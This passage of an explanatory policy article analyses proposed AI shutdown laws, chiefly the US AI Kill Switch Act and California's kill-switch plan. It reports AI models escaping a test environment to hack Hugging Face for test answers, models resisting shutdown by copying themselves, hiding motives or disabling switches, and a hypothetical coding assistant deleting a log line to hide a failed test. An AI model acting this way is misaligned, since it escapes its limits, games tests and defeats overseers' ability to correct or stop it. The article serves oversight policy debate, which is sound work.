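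As of 5 December 2026, the Act is not yet law but is likely to become so. Congress still has to pass the defence bill, as it has every year for half a century, and the President has to sign it. If that happens, American officials will know more about where exported chips are, but the Act will not give them a way to switch those chips off.

Infobae reports that Foster plans to pursue his second aim in a stricter bill for 2027, which would require advanced chips to have a licence to operate and to verify it before connecting. His party will control both houses of Congress by then, which improves the bill's chances. If the bill took effect quickly, chipmakers would probably have to start with something like Petrie's firmware design, because the sturdier versions need chips that nobody has made yet.

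## The AI Kill Switch Act: requiring a shutdown capability by law

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the US Congress, would let the government order the companies that run the most powerful AI models to shut those models down. The Chip Security Act, another bill, would require tracking exported chips, which does not stop a dangerous model. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, a week after the model-sharing site Hugging Face disclosed a break-in.

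The intruders turned out to be OpenAI's models. OpenAI had been testing how well they could carry out cyberattacks, and according to Semafor, the models attacked Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. They first had to escape the test environment and reach the internet, DW reported.

Lieu and Moran cited the break-in as an example of the risks their bill addresses, but they had a draft before either company made the break-in public. Virtualization & Cloud Review (2026) notes that the posted draft is dated 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI identified its models' involvement on 21 July.

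A kill switch is useful only once somebody knows which model to stop. OpenAI was running these models itself, so it could presumably have stopped them in minutes, but it did not identify them as the intruders until five days after Hugging Face's disclosure.

### What companies would have to be able to do

The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) leaves the details to the Secretary of Homeland Security, who would act through the head of the department's cybersecurity agency. Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the Secretary would have to issue a rule requiring companies to keep the technical ability to do four things:

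1. Stop inference, so that the model no longer produces answers.

2. End users' access to the model.

3. Suspend an account, a user or a pattern of use that the company or the Secretary considers a risk. The risk can be a serious incident, but also a violation of the law or of the company's own terms.

4. Shut the model down.

The bill doesn't explain how shutting a model down differs from stopping inference. The third ability is the most precise. For example, if criminals used many accounts to search for the same security flaw, the company could block that kind of request and keep serving its other customers.

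The Secretary must also consider requiring a graduated set of measures. A company might first slow the model down or give it less computing power, then disable one of its capabilities, and suspend or shut down the model only if those steps failed. The company might also move customers to a backup system or an earlier version of the model.

The bill only requires the Secretary to consider measures such as the ability to slow a model and the graduated framework. The sponsors' summary, published by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, says the bill would establish both, and Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* also lists several of these measures as requirements. If the Secretary left them out of the rule, a company might have no way to disable one dangerous capability, and the government would have to choose between suspending some users and stopping the whole model.

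The bill also doesn't require companies to test their switches. The cybersecurity agency would have 180 days to publish standards for shutting down a model, but they would be voluntary and could appear three months after the mandatory rule. The bill requires an audit only after the government has ordered a company to act, so the company might not discover that its switch doesn't work until it's needed. It might not be punished for the failure, because a violation caused by a technical defect doesn't count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it.

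### Which companies and models the bill covers

The bill applies to AI systems whose development used computing power that would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. A company has duties only if it runs such a system or a product that incorporates one, offers the system to others through a hosted service or something similar, and, together with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer a model only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt. The Secretary would update these definitions every year, so the thresholds could change without a new law.

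Lieu's summary refers to "covered developers", but the definition depends on who runs the model, not on who trained it. Amazon could therefore have duties for the copies of Claude on its Bedrock service if it earned enough from them, which makes sense because Amazon controls those copies. A laboratory that published its weights and ran no service of its own would probably have no duties.

If the revenue condition applies to each model separately, a company has no duties for a model in its first calendar year, because that model earned nothing the year before. Claude Fable 5 would have been exempt in June 2026, three days after its release. Counting revenue from all of a company's large models together would close this gap. The sponsors probably intended a combined count, since a new model is the one most likely to surprise its developer, but the Secretary's rule would have to make that clear.

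### What counts as an incident

The Secretary could issue an order only after determining, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- Sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- Conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
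- Concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- Loss of control, which means that the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. Examples include changing its own safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights without permission.

Only the second kind of incident requires any harm, so this power is much broader than the power to act after catastrophic incidents that TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) described. If a coding assistant deleted a line from a log to hide a failed test from the software monitoring the assistant, nobody would be hurt, but this could count as concealment, and the Secretary could then issue an order. The main limit is that the order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident.

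The Secretary can issue an order only after an incident has happened. If a company's own tests showed that a model would probably help cause a disaster next week, the Secretary could not issue an order on that ground alone.

The bill also excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming is a deliberate search for a system's flaws. Tom's Hardware observed that an event identical to the attack on Hugging Face would not appear to trigger the emergency power, because OpenAI's models carried out that attack during a test. The government might argue that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that the models had left theirs. OpenAI would have a good answer, because the bill does not define "other structured testing" that way. The sponsors could fix this by adding one sentence that ends the exclusion when a model escapes.

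The bill would not have authorised the withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June either. A jailbreak is something people do to a model, and a report that one exists is not among the four kinds of incident. But the bill doesn't restrict export controls, so the government could still have used them to withdraw the models.

### The order, the appeal and the fines

The company would carry out the order itself. According to Anadolu Agency, the Department of Homeland Security would have no direct access to companies' servers and no universal switch. The company would have to act as soon as practicable, warn users where possible and confirm that it had complied. The cybersecurity agency would then verify this, by inspecting the premises if necessary. The company would also have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, so that investigators could study what had happened and the company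 could later restore the model.

If a company received an order at noon on a Monday, it would have until noon on Wednesday to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but it would have to obey in the meantime. If it took the full two days, the Secretary would have until the following Monday to decide, and a failure to respond would count as a refusal. The model could therefore be off for a week before the company learned that its request had failed. The company would also have 60 days from receiving the order to ask the D.C. Circuit to review it. The bill has no provision for pausing the order during the court's review, though the court could presumably pause it under its ordinary powers.

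An order has no expiry date, and the bill doesn't describe how the Secretary would lift one. If the danger passed and the Secretary did nothing, the company would have to persuade the Secretary to lift the order or turn to the court.

A company that violated the law could face a fine of up to $2 million a day, or up to $20 million a day if it disobeyed an emergency order. The Secretary would first have to give it notice and a chance to be heard. These penalties would be severe for the smallest company the bill covers, which earns $500 million a year, or about $1.4 million a day. But a company that earned more than $7.3 billion a year from a model, or $20 million a day, could afford to pay the maximum fine and keep the model running. Against such a company, the government would rely more on a provision that lets the Attorney General go to federal court, because defying a judge's order would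 be much riskier than paying a fine.

### Would the bill require a phone-home check?

The bill does not mention heartbeats or expiring licences. Whether it would require them in practice depends on whether stopping inference of a company's "covered technology" means stopping only the copies the company runs or every copy of the model, wherever it is. The table compares the two readings, assuming each model and company meets the thresholds.

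| Copy | Duty covers only copies the company runs | Duty covers every copy |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 on Anthropic's servers | Anthropic already has the ability | Anthropic already has the ability |
| Gemini on a customer's connected server | No duty for this copy | Google's heartbeat probably satisfies it |
| Gemini on an air-gapped server, or Claude on a Pentagon network | No duty for this copy | The supplier must add an expiring licence or stop supplying the model |
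| Kimi K3 on a user's own machine | No duty for this copy | No known method would satisfy it |

The first reading is more natural because three of the four abilities concern accounts, users and inference, which a host controls, and the bill covers only companies that offer a model as a service. Lieu also seems to have had hosted models in mind. On 6 August, he argued that Congress should pass the bill this year because "advanced closed-weight models" were already hacking other companies (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

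On this reading, the bill mainly writes into law a shutdown ability that hosts already have. It would also prevent companies from building a service they could not stop, and give the government a power written for shutdowns, so it would not have to stretch export law. It would not add a new phone-home check for any customer.

The second reading is possible because the bill defines "covered technology" by the cost of developing it, regardless of who runs it. When updating the definitions, the Secretary would have to consider how companies make their weights available. A Secretary worried about copies on customers' machines might use that clause to extend the duty to those copies. Companies would then need something like Google's heartbeat or Microsoft's licence file.

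Anthropic has sworn that the Pentagon's copies of Claude have no kill switch. The Act would require the company to build one unless the Secretary exempted those copies.

The effect on open-weight models would be even harsher. A developer cannot stop a copy running on someone else's computer, so a large company that also sold access to its model could no longer lawfully publish the weights. Such a ban may or may not be wise, but if Congress wants one, it should vote on it openly rather than leave it to a rule about shutdown capability. Under the narrow reading, though, a hostile user can avoid the whole scheme by downloading a model.

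Even then, the bill would cover some downloaded copies. If an American cloud company ran Kimi K3 for its customers and earned $500 million a year from it, the company would have to be able to shut that service down, whatever Moonshot did.

### SB 1047 and California's new plan

California's legislature was clearer about downloaded copies in 2024. Its bill SB 1047 would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to promptly carry out a "full shutdown", according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. Like the federal bill, it applied to models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train. According to a California State Assembly analysis, developers would have needed this ability only for models "they themselves control", and downloaded models would not have contained an unremovable kill switch.

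This limit made the duty possible to meet, but it left out the copies hardest to stop. SB 1047 was stricter than the federal bill about checking compliance. The text published by the California Legislature would have required developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047. In 2025 he signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state (Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026)). The law does not require developers to be able to shut a model down.

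Newsom returned to the idea after the summer's hacking incidents, signing an executive order on 18 September 2026. The order only directed state agencies to report by 16 November on whether a kill switch was feasible, according to The Korea Times' *California governor signs executive order to develop AI 'kill switch'* (2026). Some headlines described the order as creating one.

The agencies' report recommends giving the state power to order an immediate shutdown. Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* says the power would apply when a system posed an imminent danger and its developer could not or would not contain it. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* adds that officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or of a serious risk that humans would lose control. The order would take effect at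 once, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and lift the order when the danger had passed.

This design is better than the federal bill's in several respects. California could act before anyone was hurt, but a deleted line in a log would not be enough to justify an order. The duty to lift the order also fills a gap in the federal bill.

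CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the plan would also require developers to demonstrate that they could shut down a model in an emergency. According to Khaberni's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, independent experts would regularly test the procedures, including whether a model could resist a shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers. Developers would plan with their cloud providers how to stop training, disable agents and cut off access. The deadline for reporting a serious incident would fall from 15 days, the same as in the federal bill, to 48 hours, or 24 hours if a catastrophe was imminent.

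None of this is law yet. In late November Newsom asked legislators to pass his administration's draft bills within 30 days, before he left office. That now looks very unlikely. The new legislature first meets on 7 December, for about two hours, and then adjourns until 4 January, when Governor-elect Xavier Becerra takes office, according to KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability* (2026).

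Wolffe (2026) reports in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* that Newsom said on 1 December he would issue another executive order the following week, so that agencies could start preparing for the new laws before the legislature passed them. Wolffe also quotes Becerra's promise to put "real shutdown authority into the law". Becerra's prospects are good because Democrats hold more than two-thirds of the seats in both chambers, as Wiblin notes in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*. Wiblin considers a court challenge a bigger threat to the plan than Congress overriding it.

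### The bills in Congress

The Senate has a different kill-switch bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, sponsored by Louisiana Republican John Kennedy. It would require anyone selling an advanced model in the United States to include a kill switch, but the company would decide when to use it. According to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Kennedy asked the Senate on 16 September to advance the bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected and proposed a committee to study the risks instead.

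Kennedy's approach avoids the risk that officials might misuse the switch. But it would change little for hosted models, because their developers already decide when to turn them off. It would also do nothing about a company that saw a danger and kept its model running anyway, the main case California's plan is meant to address.

The Frontier Act, a bipartisan House bill, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) listed both it and the AI Kill Switch Act as under consideration on 16 September, when the House was about to leave Washington until after the midterm elections.

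Neither chamber appears to have voted on the AI Kill Switch Act by 5 December. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January will lapse, so Lieu and Moran would have to reintroduce theirs. Lieu's party will control both houses in the next Congress, which should help. But the bill would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto, and in September he dismissed fears about AI as a hoax.

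### Copies and agents beyond the switch

A shutdown order might come too late. Semafor notes that capable models can try to resist shutdown by copying themselves across the internet, hiding their motives or disabling the switch, and that developers have already caught models attempting all three. An order to OpenAI would not stop a copy of its model on a server in another country.

Supporters can reply that copying a model as large as Kimi K3 takes hours, and that running the copy requires many data-centre chips, whose owner might well notice. The federal bill also counts a model's unauthorised access to its own weights as an incident in itself. The Secretary could therefore act before a copy left the building if somebody detected the access and reported it quickly, but the bill's 15-day reporting deadline is far too long for this.

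A model becomes harder to shut down as copies spread to more owners. One order can stop every copy that a single company runs, but if fifty unrelated owners have copies, officials must find and persuade each of them, and most would be too small for the bill to cover. Khaberni reports that California's agencies acknowledged how hard it is to disable models already running on independent servers. A legal shutdown duty is therefore most valuable while the developer still has the only copies.

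An AI agent can also keep running after its original model is shut off. An agent consists of a model and a program that passes the model's instructions to other software, and the program often runs on a different machine from the model. The program can switch to another model automatically when it gets an error message, and careful businesses set theirs up to do so. If the Secretary ordered one company to stop serving a misbehaving agent, the agent might continue a second later with a competitor's model or an open-weight one.

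The replacement model might be less capable, and it might not share the fault that caused the incident. But if the agent's written instructions were the problem, the new model could follow them too. The bill lets the Secretary give orders only to the company involved in the incident, and a competitor whose model had just taken over might not have had an incident yet. Officials would do better to act against the agent's program as well, by having its host stop it and cancelling the passwords and payment accounts it used. California's proposal to include agents in shutdown plans is a step in this direction.

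### Hospitals, hostile officials and attacks on the switch

A shutdown can also harm people who depend on the model. When Senator Paul objected to Kennedy's bill, he asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. Most such products would be too small for the House bill's requirements to apply to them directly. But a prescription checker built on a large hosted model would stop working if the government shut that model down, and doctors using it might get no warning.

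The bill favours measures short of a full shutdown. The Secretary must consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the rule, and might require companies to keep an earlier version of a model ready as a backup. A backup would have worked well in June, when Opus 4.8 was available throughout, but would work badly if the earlier version had the same dangerous flaw. The bill does not explicitly require the Secretary to consider hospitals or power grids again when issuing an order, although a proportionate order should take them into account. Congress could easily add an explicit requirement.

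Officials might also misuse the power. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* says "the catch" is that the Trump administration would decide when to use the switch. The worry is plausible because a federal judge found in August that the same administration had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. The Act defines an incident so broadly that officials who wanted to punish a developer could probably find one.

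The bill would impose more conditions than the June order had to meet. The Secretary would have to identify an incident, consult two other officials, keep the order proportionate and report to Congress. The company would have a clear route to court. However, its first appeal would go to the official who issued the order, the report to Congress would have no deadline, and the public could not use freedom-of-information laws to get non-public information that companies had submitted. If orders expired after a week unless a judge extended them, the government could still act within hours, but a politically motivated shutdown would be much harder to sustain.

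Finally, an intruder who gained control of a developer's shutdown system could cut off millions of users, and a forged shutdown order might do the same without any hacking. Hosted models already carry this risk, because every host can turn its service off. A law requiring a shutdown capability might even reduce the risk if it also required companies to verify that orders were genuine and to have two employees approve a full shutdown.

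The attacker could also be the model, trying to keep itself running. Wiblin describes California's plan as requiring kill switches that a company's own AIs can't compromise. This would mean keeping the shutdown system on separate machines that the model has no permission to change, and testing whether it can tamper with them anyway. The federal bill makes sabotage of a shutdown instruction grounds for an emergency order, but by then the company may be unable to obey it.

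Extending the duty to customers' own servers would create new targets. A hospital that runs a model with no outside connection is safe from an attack on its supplier, but would lose that safety if the law made the supplier add a heartbeat. Mark Beall, president of The AI Policy Network, which supports the federal bill, compared shutdown controls to brakes, which he called "the reason cars go fast". The comparison works well for a company stopping its own service, but a mandatory heartbeat would also stop the hospital's model whenever it lost its connection to the supplier.
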